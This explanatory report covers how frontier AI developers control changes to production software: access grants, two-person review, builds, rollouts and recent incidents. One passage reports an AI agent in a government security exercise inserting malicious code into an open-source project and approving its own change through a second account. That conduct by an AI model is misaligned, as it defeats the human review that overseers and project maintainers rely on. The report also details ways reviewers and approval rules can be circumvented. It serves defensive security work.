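# Controlling who and what can change the software in frontier AI developers' data centers

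## How a change reaches a data center, and what can go wrong

Change control is the practice of deciding who and what may alter the software that a data center runs, and of checking each alteration before it takes effect. The most important part of the data center is production, meaning the machines and services that do real work for users or hold sensitive assets, as opposed to test systems. A change is any alteration to what production runs, including program code, configuration, policy, data files, operating systems and firmware (the low-level software inside chips and circuit boards).

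Large operators make such changes often. Amazon Web Services (2021), Amazon's cloud division, told the US standards agency NIST that its automated systems deploy changes to production several times a day, mostly with no engineer watching. Code changes even faster on research clusters, the machines that AI developers use for training, evaluation and experiments, and the same rules are harder to apply there.

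### One change, from edit to fleet

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer wants to improve the software that serves a model to users. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) describes such a system at Microsoft, in which a gateway receives each request, a load balancer picks a machine, and an inference engine on that machine loads the model and computes the answer. The engineer plans to rewrite the part of the engine that picks the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Some of the fuller public accounts of how companies release a change like this come from cloud companies rather than AI developers, so the description below relies on Google's and Amazon's.

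The engineer could in principle skip this path by logging in to a production machine and changing it by hand, so companies limit who can do this. Standing access is permission that an account holds all the time, even when its owner doesn't need it. Just-in-time access is permission that someone requests for a stated reason and that expires automatically. Under two-party authorization, a person may use a sensitive permission only after a second person approves the request. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes combining just-in-time access with two-party authorization to protect model weights. These are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, and anyone who copies them has the model. An employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission later expires.

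Normally, an engineer edits the source code and asks for a two-person review, in which someone other than the author must approve the change before it takes effect. Google requires this for most of its code, according to a description last updated in May 2024. At Amazon Web Services, code reaches production through a chain of automated steps called a pipeline, which blocks any unreviewed change. When the pipeline is fully automated, the review is the last manual approval before the change starts handling customers' requests.

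Next, a build system turns the source code into a program that machines can run. Amazon's builds have no network access, and Google keeps its build system locked down and separate from the employees who request builds. An engineer who built the software on a laptop instead might include unreviewed code, accidentally or deliberately. Google's system also produces provenance, a signed record of the source code, build steps and dependencies used to produce a piece of software. Dependencies are outside software, often free libraries, that the program needs. Code signing adds a cryptographic signature that shows who vouched for the software and whether anyone has altered it since.

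The pipeline then tests the program in several environments, the last of them as close to production as the team can make it. Before the new version starts in production, an automatic deployment check tests whether it meets the rules for the service it will run as. *Deploying Code*, a chapter by Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues in a Google handbook, explains that the check has to look at the software itself, not only at who is deploying it, because that person may be making a mistake or may mean harm. A version that passes runs under a service identity, the cryptographic identity that other systems use to decide what a program may reach. At Google, a program that fails the check does not receive a service identity.

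Even then, a company releases the change to a small part of production first and widens the release only while measurements stay healthy. This is called a staged rollout. Amazon Web Services starts with a single virtual machine or container, which typically handles at most ten percent of the requests in its location. It continues with a region that has little traffic, then a busier one, then several at once. After each stage it waits for faults to show. This wait, called bake time, lasts at least an hour after the first machine and at least 12 hours after the first region. A typical change reaches every region in four or five business days. If errors or delays cross a threshold during the rollout, the pipeline returns production to the previous version, which is called a rollback.

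An urgent fix cannot wait five days, so operators keep a logged emergency override for skipping normal controls during an outage. Engineers often call this "break-glass" access. It is also an obvious route for an attacker.

### Mistakes, insiders and tampered tools

Honest mistakes are well documented publicly because companies explain outages to their customers. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* describes an outage on 11 December 2024, when the company rolled out a new service to collect measurements from its clusters, which are groups of machines managed together. The service had worked on a test cluster the day before. Engineers merged the change at 2:23 pm, and the pipeline applied it to every cluster between 2:51 and 3:20. The outage affected customers from 3:16, and the last cluster recovered at 7:38. A faulty configuration had made every machine send resource-intensive requests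 to Kubernetes, the software that manages the clusters. The load grew with the size of the cluster, so the test did not reveal the problem, and stored network addresses hid the failure while the rollout continued. The overload also locked engineers out of the controls they needed to remove the service.

Other mistakes are much harder to notice. In late August 2025, Anthropic changed the code its model Claude uses to pick tokens, much like the engineer in the example. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that the change exposed an old fault in a compiler, the tool that translates code into machine instructions. In certain configurations, the fault sometimes excluded the most probable token. Anthropic's usual validation, which included benchmarks, spot checks and a first release to small "canary" groups, did not catch this, partly because Claude often recovers from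 isolated mistakes. Anthropic rolled the change back for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September.

Insider risk is harm done through an employee's access, whether by the employee or by someone who has taken over the account. It makes sense to group the two because a machine that receives a command from an engineer's account cannot tell which of them sent it. SLSA's *Supply chain threats*, part of an open specification for protecting software against tampering, cites the cryptocurrency exchange SushiSwap, where a contractor with access to the code pushed a change that redirected money to the contractor. Two-person review could have caught that change, but it offers less protection when an attacker can also supply the approval. Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, reports that hackers used compromised login tokens for the code-hosting site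 GitHub to push and approve malicious packages of LiteLLM, a tool for connecting programs to language models.

Tampered tools and dependencies can reach a developer without anyone at the company doing anything wrong, because they arrive inside something the developer trusts. For example, attackers broke into the build platform of the software company SolarWinds and planted a program that added malicious behavior during each build, so reading the source code would not have revealed it.

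A wave of attacks in May 2026 affected AI developers. Journal du Net's *Supply chain attack* counts 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, all published under TanStack's real identity and with valid SLSA provenance. The malware stole credentials and used them to spread. It got from one developer's infected device into the software kits that the French AI company Mistral offers its customers, and the malicious versions stayed available for about three hours. The Hacker News' *TanStack Supply Chain Attack Hits Two OpenAI Employee Devices, Forces macOS Updates* (2026) reports that it also reached two employee devices at OpenAI. Those employees had access to code repositories that held signing certificates for OpenAI's phone and desktop apps. OpenAI replaced the certificates and says the attack did not compromise production.

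No single control works against all of these threats. The table draws on threat lists from Spradlin and colleagues and from SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*.

| Control | Honest mistake | Malicious or compromised insider | Tampered tool or dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited access | Fewer people can cause one by hand | One account alone opens less | Stolen credentials open less |
| Two-person review | Catches many | Raises the attacker's cost; fails against two colluding or stolen accounts | Weak, since outside code often gets less review |
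| Isolated build with provenance | Keeps unreviewed local code out | Hinders tampering during the build | Can show what went in, not whether it is safe |
| Code signing and deployment check | Stop software that skipped a required step | Stop it too, unless the insider uses the emergency override | Pass whatever the official build produced |
| Tests and staged rollout | Catch visible faults, miss some quiet ones | Miss a quiet backdoor | Miss a quiet backdoor |

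As the last row shows, a slow, careful rollout can miss a backdoor, a hidden way in that does nothing until its maker uses it. The rollout widens a release as long as errors and delays stay normal. A backdoor changes neither, so it can sit through five days of bake time and reach the whole fleet on schedule. Signatures can stop a backdoor slipped in from outside the pipeline, but they don't catch mistakes in legitimate changes. OpenAI's measurement service was a legitimate change that went out through the company's own pipeline, so a signature on it would have been valid.

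### What an AI developer stands to lose

The most familiar harm is a loss of availability, which is expensive but temporary. OpenAI's services were down or degraded for more than four hours in the December 2024 incident. A year later, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025), a network routing mistake degraded several Claude models for 78 minutes until engineers reverted it.

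The theft of model weights can't be undone, and Anthropic points out that a thief could run the model on outside machines, beyond the company's monitoring and safeguards. Two-party authorization makes it harder for an employee, or someone using an employee's account, to fetch the weights. But the inference engine has to load them to work, so the serving program in effect has standing access. A malicious change to that program could read the weights without any employee asking for permission. The defenses against this are review, the build and the deployment check. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the environments that hold the weights, which helps because the files are so large. In May 2025 it called this control preliminary.

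The safeguards are also production software. Anthropic runs classifiers beside Claude Opus 4, which are language models with a narrower purpose than the main model. They read inputs and outputs as they pass and block a narrow range of harmful information, at first only about biological weapons. Vetted customers can get exemptions from some of this blocking. A faulty update to a classifier, a routing change that sends requests around it, or an overly broad exemption could each remove the protection while the service keeps running. Users complain about an outage within minutes, but nobody may report a classifier that has stopped blocking, because the people best placed to notice are those who wanted it removed.

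### Who controls which layer

A developer that rents machines controls only the upper layers of the data center. The bottom layer is the building, with its power, cooling and locks. The next layers are the hardware, the firmware and the host system, which consists of the operating system and the software that divides a physical machine among customers. The cluster software sits above these and starts and supervises programs across many machines. The model code is the top layer.

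The cloud company normally controls everything up to the host system. Amazon Web Services describes its services as a package of hardware, firmware and software for which it takes "complete operational responsibility". Either the cloud company or the developer may control the cluster software. OpenAI operates hundreds of Kubernetes clusters itself, and it made the change that broke them. The model code belongs to the developer, but the tools underneath it may not. The compiler fault that affected Claude was in the software that translates code for Google's TPU chips, and Anthropic had to work with the compiler's engineers on a fix.

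A change also has to reach more places when a model is sold through several clouds. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and offers it directly, through Amazon Bedrock and through Google Cloud's Vertex AI. In August 2025, another fault at Anthropic sent some short requests to servers set up for very long ones. Anthropic began deploying the fix on 4 September. The rollout finished by 16 September on its own platform and Vertex AI, and by 18 September on Bedrock.

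So a developer's own controls cover part of the path. Its deployment check can confirm that the right serving program is starting, but the check runs on a host system and firmware that another company updates. In principle, tampering with either could expose the model weights or falsify the check's result. Anthropic counts attacks on cloud infrastructure providers among its supply-chain threats. It says that outside partners who host its models must have equivalent controls, including multi-party code review, integrity checks and approval of access for model deployments. A developer's evidence that a partner has these controls depends largely on what the partner will show it or let an auditor see.

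### Where the evidence comes from

Most public information comes from the companies themselves. Descriptions such as Google's and Amazon's are more informative about how a control should work than about how often it fails. They also go out of date. Amazon's 2021 filing, for example, reprints an article from June 2020. Incident reports are more trustworthy about failures, even though the same companies write them, because the companies admit things in them that they would rather not, and because customers can compare the stated times with their own experience. However, these reports mostly cover failures that somebody noticed.

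There are few academic studies, and they too are close to the companies. Ranganathan and colleagues, all Microsoft staff, classified 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025. They attributed about 60 percent to the inference engine and about 20 percent to infrastructure, and found that monitoring detected about 74 percent of the incidents automatically. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which also draws on Microsoft's services, names infrastructure as the primary cause instead, possibly because it sorts incidents differently or covers other services. Neither breakdown shows how many incidents began with a change, which matters most here. Ranganathan and colleagues sort incidents by what failed, so they count bad deployment templates under infrastructure and rollout problems under operations. None of their four categories covers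 deliberate harm.

Audits let someone outside a company examine its controls. Anthropic reports security certifications that required audits and says that earlier outside audits led to important suggestions for the design of its controls. A reader can learn from a certificate that the company passed, but seldom what the auditor tested or which exceptions remained. In the same document, Anthropic lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the work it still had to do.

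## Limiting who can touch production

Review, isolated builds and staged rollouts protect production only if engineers cannot bypass them by logging in to a machine. To close this route, a company needs to list every account that can alter production, remove standing access, grant access just in time instead, require hardware security keys, and add two-party authorization for the most sensitive systems, in roughly that order. A company that starts with two-party authorization may build an elaborate approval process around the model weights while an old deployment account can still read them without approval.

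### Listing the accounts

The list of who can touch production has to include not only people who log in to servers but also cloud administrators, the accounts that deploy software automatically, outside contractors, and anyone who can edit the access rules, since that person can grant every other permission. Pipelines are easy to overlook. According to OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), which describes its training clusters, the company restricts who can create, access or start infrastructure pipelines because the pipeline service has access to secrets such as passwords and access keys. Without the restriction, an engineer with no login to production could write a pipeline that fetches the secrets and uses them.

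A first search may turn up many forgotten accounts. Microsoft reported in September 2024 that it had removed 730,000 unused applications and 5.75 million inactive tenants, which are separate directories of users and permissions in its cloud, as part of its Secure Future Initiative, a security program begun the previous November.

In late November 2023, Russian state hackers guessed the password of an account in an old Microsoft test tenant that didn't require a second login factor. From there they reached a leftover test application with elevated permissions in Microsoft's corporate systems, and they used it to read senior executives' email. If Microsoft had listed who had access by asking each team who works on important systems, it would probably have missed this application. It is safer to go through the sensitive systems one by one and list every account each one accepts.

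Contractors can also gain access they were not meant to have. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labeling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets a program use a model. They used it for work outside their assignments and could reach Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. The contractors took no weights, and nothing suggests that the key could have changed production. But the route stayed open for several weeks before an outside tip alerted Anthropic in April 2026, and the company then contained it within 90 minutes.

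### From standing to temporary access

Once a team has the list, it can compare each account's permissions with its logged activity. If nobody has used a permission for several months, the team can usually remove it without much argument. Just-in-time access helps with permissions that people use, but only rarely.

Suppose an engineer needs a certain production permission for two hours a month. If the engineer holds it permanently, a thief who steals the login can use the permission at any time. If the engineer requests it only when needed, the account holds it for 24 hours a year, or about 0.3 percent of the time. This helps a lot against a thief who has the login but can't request the permission. It helps much less against an attacker who controls the engineer's laptop, because the attacker can wait for the next grant or request one in the engineer's name.

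Temporary permissions should also be narrow, but the right role can be hard to find. An engineer who needs one storage folder may know of a broad role that gives access to the whole storage system, but not of a narrower one. OpenAI addressed this in AccessManager, the internal service its employees use to get permissions. An employee searches for the resource, and GPT-4 suggests roles that give access to it. The employee can reject a bad suggestion, and for some roles the approvers can too.

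Both companies have since reported more work on standing access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company's security team began a company-wide effort in early April 2026 that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and most teams had met the criteria for returning to their normal work by early summer. Anthropic says the effort reduced the number of employee and program accounts that always have access to systems holding model weights or customer data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company reduced standing privileges in its research environments and removed shared services that might have been vulnerable.

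Neither company gives a number, so "reducing" could mean that a few accounts lost their access or that almost all of them did. Some standing access to such systems must still have existed until then, almost a year after Anthropic published its description of two-party control. Outsiders would learn much more from a yearly count of the accounts with standing access to read model weights, and it's hard to see how that number alone would help an attacker.

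### Hardware keys

Just-in-time access protects production only if the login behind it is secure. According to IT Brief New Zealand, attackers can intercept or redirect codes sent by text message and approval prompts sent to a phone, while a physical security key verifies both the user and the website. In a common attack, the victim types a password and a code into a copy of the login page, and the attacker immediately enters both on the real one. This fails with a security key because the key signs a response tied to the address of the site that asked for it, so a response made for the fake site won't work on the real one. OpenAI uses such keys internally.

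A hardware key protects the moment of login. After that, malicious software on the employee's laptop may be able to steal or use the session held by the browser or command-line tool. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's document, lists ten controls that protect model weights, some of which address this problem. Anthropic makes privileged cloud identities log in again every hour, authorizes individual devices, and rejects privileged operations from unapproved network locations. A thief with a copied session would therefore have less than an hour to use it, and only from an approved location.

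### How an employee gets access to model weights

Under Anthropic's two-party control, described earlier, an employee uses a security key and gives a reason for the request, a second party approves it, and the permission later expires. Anthropic says that software enforces these steps, so the rule doesn't depend on employees remembering it. The second party has to approve each request when it is made. A manager who approved a whole team's access in January couldn't know whether a request in June would come from a team member or from someone who had taken over a team member's account. The permission expires automatically, so nobody has to remember to remove it. Anthropic expects the control to make a thief who takes over one account less likely to get the weights, and to leave the security team with less access to monitor. It presents the control as a standard practice that other security-conscious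 organizations had already established.

OpenAI's AccessManager, as the company described it in June 2024, handles many kinds of resource, whereas Anthropic describes one rule for one asset. Each resource has its own policy, strict or flexible, that sets who must approve a request. For storage that contains model weights, the policy requires approval from more than one party, and the permission expires after a set time unless someone renews it.

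With a general service like this, engineers learn one procedure and security staff can see all the grants in one place. However, each system's protection depends on its policy, so the people who can edit policies are as powerful as the approvers, because they can change the number of required approvals from two to zero. A company with such a service should require two-party authorization for policy changes too. OpenAI also writes that research sometimes makes exceptions vital, with other controls to compensate for them, but it does not say how many exist.

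A later document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, keeps the main elements. It lists multi-factor login, multi-party approval and detailed logging among the protections for unreleased model weights, and says the company regularly reviews the access controls on interfaces to those weights. Its wording is looser on the granting of interface access, which it says only that the company "may" monitor and log. A regulator or customer who relies on the document should ask whether the company does so in practice.

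Anthropic's security standard from May 2025 covers only "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process model weights. It excludes "sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it for a limited time. Anthropic therefore did not claim to be protected against the employees who use the two-party control. The control still makes an attack harder for an outsider with one stolen account, and it may well deter a dishonest employee. But it isn't evidence that two colluding employees, or one with a plausible excuse, would be stopped.

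More than a year later, little had changed. According to ai.rud.is, the August 2026 risk report still puts sophisticated insiders out of scope, and Anthropic says no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the higher bar. The public version lists two-party approval among the ten controls but redacts caveats on six of them without identifying which six, so an outsider cannot tell whether two-party approval has a known weakness.

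### Choosing approvers and time limits

Whoever sets up two-party authorization has to decide who may approve requests. A close colleague can judge whether a request makes sense, but may be a friend who doesn't want to seem distrustful. Someone on the security team is more independent but usually knows less about the work. A person who reports to the requester is a poor choice for either judgment or independence. One reasonable arrangement is to let colleagues approve access to ordinary production systems, but require an approver from outside the team for access to model weights and signing keys.

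Each additional approver also gives an attacker another chance. Suppose any of ten colleagues can approve a request, and each has a 20 percent chance of approving a bogus one. An attacker who can ask them one after another, without any of them hearing about earlier refusals, succeeds about 89 percent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰, if the ten decide independently). A refusal should therefore close the request for everyone and alert the security team.

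The system also has to verify that the second party is a different person. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave models real internet access during a security exercise. According to ai.rud.is, one agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and used another account under its control to approve its own change. A company's internal accounts are harder to create than accounts on a public website, but an administrator who can create employee accounts or reset other people's login keys could approve their own changes in the same way.

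A long access grant gives a thief more time, but a short one interrupts people in the middle of a repair, and they respond by asking for exceptions or requesting access before they need it. Anthropic and OpenAI both say that grants expire, but not after how long. Anthropic's hourly login confirms that the same person is still there, not that they still need access. A sensible starting point is to set the limit slightly above the time the work usually takes. A job that has to run for days should run under an automated account with its own narrow permissions, not on an engineer's repeatedly renewed grant.

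The greatest practical danger is probably that approvers stop reading the requests. Someone who receives thirty a day, all of them legitimate, learns that approving is always the right answer. If approvers let through 95 percent of bogus requests, the second approval adds little protection, even though every log entry shows that two people took part. To check for this, a company can record how long approvers take and how often they refuse, and it can send harmless test requests with a poor justification to see who approves them. Automating routine work also helps by reducing the number of requests. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives a refusal rate in its description, so readers can't judge from those descriptions how much the second person adds in practice.

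### Automated accounts

Much of production runs on automated accounts, which can't touch a security key or explain why they need access. Some of them need permanent access, as the serving software does to the weights. If people lose permanent access but programs keep it, the main effect is that an attacker has to take over a program instead of a person's account.

The system can limit the damage in several ways. It can give a program a credential that lasts minutes or hours and replace it automatically, so a stolen copy soon stops working. It can accept the credential only from particular machines. It can also restrict each program to the files it needs, so the program that serves one model can't read another model's files. Anthropic now requires its internal services to verify each other's identity before they communicate, so a program can't get data merely by being on the same network.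 OpenAI uses role-based rules to decide which people and programs may read or change secrets.

After these measures, the remaining risk comes from whoever can change the program, so approving code changes is part of the same problem. AI agents make access even harder to control because they act through automated accounts but choose their own actions. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) says that giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service is now routine, although the company would have rejected this a year earlier.

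### Removing human access altogether

Some companies have gone beyond approvals and tried to design production so that people rarely or never log in. Google's handbook *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020) describes the company's version, Zero Touch Prod, which requires every change to production to be made by automation, checked beforehand by software, or made through an audited emergency route.

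The handbook describes a "safe proxy" as one way to do this. An engineer who wants to stop a job on a cluster sends the command to the proxy, a program that checks the command against written rules, logs it, asks for a second person's approval if the rules require one, and then carries it out. Only the proxy has permission to act on the cluster. It can also slow down a dangerous operation, for instance by restarting machines gradually when the engineer has asked to restart them all. Google estimated that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or reduced about 13 percent of the outages it had evaluated. The estimate covers mistakes, and Google gave no comparable figure for malicious insiders. Someone also has to maintain the proxy, work can stop if it fails, and an attacker who takes it over can do anything it is allowed to do.

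Amazon Web Services runs its virtual machines on Nitro, a system of hardware and software. The company's paper *The Security Design of the AWS Nitro System* says that the hosts have no login mechanism. Operators doing maintenance can use only a limited set of commands, which the system authenticates, authorizes and logs. None of these commands gives access to customers' data or to the memory of their virtual machines, and the company says that even its most privileged operators cannot get around these restrictions.

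Google's proxy restricts how an employee may act, but its rules can permit almost any command if a second person agrees. A Nitro host offers an AI developer a stronger guarantee, because it has no command for reading a customer's memory and so no approver can allow it. The drawback is that engineers cannot look around inside a host that fails in an unexpected way. They have to replace it or extend its software.

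The Nitro claim has some independent support. Amazon hired the security firm NCC Group to review the architecture, and the firm reported in 2023 that it had found no gaps in the design that would compromise Amazon's claims. This is better evidence than Amazon's word alone because NCC Group endorsed specific statements under its own name, such as that employees have no way to log in to the host. But Amazon paid for the review, and a design review can't establish that every host in the fleet follows the design, or that later versions still do.

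Even a perfect design of this kind has two limits. Amazon updates the software on the hosts, so anyone who could get a malicious update through its release process might be able to add the login that the design leaves out. The claim also covers only Amazon's side, so a developer that rents Nitro machines still has to remove its own employees' access to the virtual machines that run on them.

### The key that made logins unnecessary

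In May and June 2023, hackers whom the US government and Microsoft linked to China read email at 22 organizations, including the US State Department, affecting more than 500 people. This is the best-documented failure in this area, and it did not involve misuse of an approval process. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that examined major incidents, published its findings on the intrusion in 2024.

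When someone logs in to an online service, an identity system usually issues a token, a short signed statement of who the user is. Other services check the signature before letting the user in. The hackers had obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign tokens for consumer accounts, so they could create valid tokens themselves. A flaw in Microsoft's software also let tokens signed with that key open business and government email.

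Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it in 2021. The company replaced its consumer signing keys by hand, but stopped replacing them in 2021 after the procedure contributed to a major outage. It left the key in service two years too long because it feared breaking production. The board judged the intrusion preventable and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Microsoft had not noticed the intrusion, which the State Department discovered from its own logs.

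How the hackers got the key remains unknown. In September 2023 Microsoft suggested that they had probably found it in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved after a failure. In March 2024 it corrected this, acknowledging that it had not found a crash dump containing the key. Microsoft couldn't reconstruct the theft even with its resources, so a smaller company should not count on being able to reconstruct one from its logs.

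Security keys, written justifications and second approvers would not have stopped the forged tokens, because someone who forges a token doesn't have to log in or request access. Signing keys therefore belong near the top of the list of accounts. They are usually protected by a hardware security module, a device that signs data without releasing the key. Automatic key replacement limits how long a stolen key works. Each service should also check that a token comes from the right issuer for that kind of account.

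Microsoft has since reported all three. In September 2024 it said that its main identity systems generated, stored and automatically replaced their signing keys in hardware modules. By April 2025 it had moved the signing service for consumer accounts to virtual machines that protect their memory from the host. A single hardened software library was also checking 90 percent of the tokens that its business identity system issued for Microsoft's own applications, and 92 percent of employees' productivity accounts used login methods that resist phishing. These measures match the weaknesses that the board identified, and the percentages show how much is unfinished. However, the figures are Microsoft's own, and they do not explain how the old key got out.

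OpenAI wrote in 2024 that the identity system for its research clusters is built on Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service for businesses. In principle, someone who could forge Entra ID's tokens might impersonate both the employee who requests access to the weights and the colleagues who approve the request.

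## Requiring a second person to approve each change

An attacker who can't log in to production can still reach it by changing a program that runs there, such as the serving program, which has standing access to the weights. Two-person review prevents this. Spradlin and colleagues describe code review as a form of multi-party authorization, because nobody can submit a change alone. They add that review must be mandatory, since it won't deter an attacker who can opt out.

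### How software enforces the rule

A company keeps its source code in a repository, a shared store that records every version. Engineers edit the code in separate copies called branches, and the build system normally takes production code from only one, often called the main or deployment branch. To change that branch, an engineer opens a pull request, which shows the proposed edits line by line so that colleagues can comment on and approve them.

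The basic control is to make the main branch a protected branch. The code-hosting server then rejects edits sent directly to the branch and accepts only pull requests with a set number of approvals. Companies can configure this on GitHub and similar services such as GitLab and Bitbucket. But this setting alone leaves a dishonest author several ways around it. Suppose the engineer from the earlier example, who rewrites the code for picking tokens, means harm.

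The engineer could approve their own pull request, so the server has to reject approvals from the author. But a pull request can have several authors. If a colleague opens it and the engineer then adds edits, the server may treat the engineer as a reviewer and let the engineer approve their own lines. A safer rule is to ignore approvals from anyone who edited the pull request.

The engineer could also submit a harmless version, get it approved, and add the malicious lines just before merging. To prevent this, the server can cancel existing approvals whenever the code changes. An author who corrects a spelling mistake after approval then has to ask for approval again. Anthropic uses Claude to make the re-review of minor updates to approved pull requests more efficient. In *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of a financial technology startup, one engineer reported that review added little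 when it meant approving unchanged edits again. A company can avoid some of these repeat approvals by cancelling an approval only when the proposed lines differ from those the reviewer saw.

Reviewers also cannot make an approval conditional. At the same startup, an engineer approved two pull requests "with one precondition", a fix for a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. The platform recorded two ordinary approvals, and the lead's account merged both changes without the fix. A reviewer with a condition should withhold approval until the author has met it.

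If any colleague can approve a change, an engineer who modifies the inference engine can pick a friend who knows nothing about it. To prevent this, a file in the repository lists which team owns which folders, and the server merges a change to a folder only after someone on the owning team approves it. The ownership file needs an owner too. Otherwise the engineer could submit one small change that removes the inference team from the list, then a second change to the inference engine that the team is never asked to review.

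AI developers can separately verify who wrote an edit by requiring signed commits. A commit is a saved set of edits. In Git, the most common system for tracking versions, the author's name on a commit is just text, so anyone can type a colleague's name. A signed commit carries a cryptographic signature made with the author's private key, and the server can reject commits whose signature doesn't match a registered employee. This stops an attacker who has stolen a password but not the signing key. A signature does not show that the edits are safe, and malware on the employee's laptop may also be able to use the key.

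An administrator who can change these settings could switch off protection, merge an unreviewed change, and switch protection back on a minute later. Spradlin and colleagues advise companies to require peer review for every configuration change to the pipeline, and to look for every way an administrator could change production without review. For the protection settings, this means keeping them in a reviewed file where the hosting service allows it, and alerting the security team when anyone changes them by hand.

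### What Google, Anthropic and OpenAI require

Besides the second-person review described earlier, Google requires a system's owners to approve changes to it. By default, the settings that a service receives when it starts must go through the same review, so an engineer cannot avoid review by changing a setting instead of the program. The rules for each service's deployment check are also code that needs review. Google keeps readable source code for at least 18 months, even if the code never entered the main repository, so an investigator can find out what ran.

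Google acknowledges gaps in its review process. When engineers import outside code, they check that the change is appropriate, for example that it is the latest version, but often nobody at Google has reviewed each edit by the outside developers. Some machine-learning development is also exempt from review before deployment and relies on other controls.

Anthropic's May 2025 rules focus on the repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure. For these, the company requires signed commits and additional reviews for some changes, and assigns critical paths to designated teams. It says these measures do not significantly slow its engineers. It does not specify which changes need additional reviews or how many, so an outsider can't tell whether the same requirements apply to the serving program, which reads the weights but may be in another repository.

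As of June 2024, OpenAI required multi-party approval to merge code into the deployment branch for its research infrastructure. The company describes its infrastructure in reviewed files, and an automated system enforces the expected configuration on every change, usually several times a day. This should make it harder for an unreviewed manual change to last. However, "multi-party" could mean an author and one reviewer, or two reviewers besides the author, so anyone judging such a control would need to find out which.

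For a company setting up its own rules, one approval by an owner is a sensible minimum for every change that reaches production. A second approval, from outside the author's team, makes sense for code that touches model weights, signing keys, safety classifiers or the review settings. Applying the stricter rule everywhere would use up reviewers' attention on changes that can't do much damage.

### What a second reviewer adds

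Suppose a reviewer misses 20 percent of bad changes. If a second reviewer is just as good and the two make their mistakes independently, both miss only 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2). But if the second reviewer tends to overlook the same problems, and misses half of what the first one missed, 10 percent get through (0.2 × 0.5). These figures are invented for illustration.

Two reviewers may miss the same flaw because they learned the same habits on the same team, because the author's description misled them both, or because the second relaxed after seeing that the first had approved. A company can make this less likely by choosing reviewers from different teams, giving them different jobs (one checks that the code works, the other looks for ways to abuse it), and hiding each verdict until both are in.

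A malicious author can improve the odds of getting a flaw past review in two ways. The first is to choose the least careful reviewer, if authors are allowed to choose, because that person will miss more flaws than average. Assigning reviewers at random from among the owners helps. The second is to try again after being caught, because a reviewer who spots a subtle flaw will usually take it for an honest mistake. If a single reviewer misses 20 percent of flaws, three separate attempts give the attacker a 49 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8³). The security team should therefore be told about serious flaws that reviewers catch, as well as those that reach production.

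### How much reviewers notice

In *Modern Code Review*, Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018) studied ordinary code review at Google, where most of them worked. They analyzed the logs of about 9 million reviewed changes from January 2014 to July 2016, interviewed 12 employees, and asked 98 engineers about a change each had recently submitted, receiving 44 usable replies. The median change altered 24 lines and had one reviewer, and fewer than a quarter of changes had more than one. Most changes received no comment apart from the approval.

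In a survey at Google, all 44 respondents agreed that code review was valuable, but only two said that the comments on their change had found a bug. An early employee who introduced review at Google told researchers that its main purpose was to make code understandable to other developers, which helps explain why respondents valued it even when it found no bugs. Review also meant that more than one person knew each piece of code.

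Reviewers caught two bugs in the 44 changes, but nobody knows what share of the bugs that was because nobody knows how many the changes contained. To measure how many flaws reviewers miss, a researcher has to plant flaws in the code they review. The study also included no interviews with developers who work with specialist security reviewers.

*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) reports an online experiment in which 146 participants, most of them working software developers, each reviewed a code change with one planted security flaw. Eighty of them received code with an SQL injection flaw, a well-known type in which a program pastes a user's input into a database command, so that a cleverly written input can alter the command. The other 66 received code that failed to check a quantity supplied by the user. Both flaws come from trusting input without checking it,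 but 65 percent of the first group found the SQL injection, while only 14 of the 66 (21 percent, although the paper's text gives 18) found the less familiar flaw.

The researchers then told those who had missed the vulnerability that the code contained one, and asked them to look again. Another 20 found it, but the remaining 60, or 41 percent of all participants, did not.

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested whether better instructions would help reviewers find security flaws. Its 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of Java code with two planted flaws. One wrote users' unencrypted passwords and email addresses to a log when an error occurred, and the other used MD5, a method of scrambling data that security specialists have long considered broken. Some participants received no special instructions, others were asked to focus on security, and two further groups also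 got a security checklist, either general or tailored to the code.

| Instructions | Participants | Found the password in the log | Found the broken MD5 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Focus on security | 41 | 46% | 61% |

The checklists brought no significant further improvement, even one that the researchers had tailored to the planted flaws. Some participants without the security instruction said they had been checking structure and readability. Three thought that finding the broken method wasn't their responsibility. One of the three assumed that a separate security assessment would follow, but if everyone at a company assumes this, no one checks the code for security flaws.

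The easiest improvement is therefore to tell reviewers of sensitive code to look for security problems, and to make clear that no one else will. This will probably help less in daily work than in the experiment, because engineers who see the same reminder on every pull request may stop reading it. Naming a security reviewer for the most sensitive folders should have a more lasting effect.

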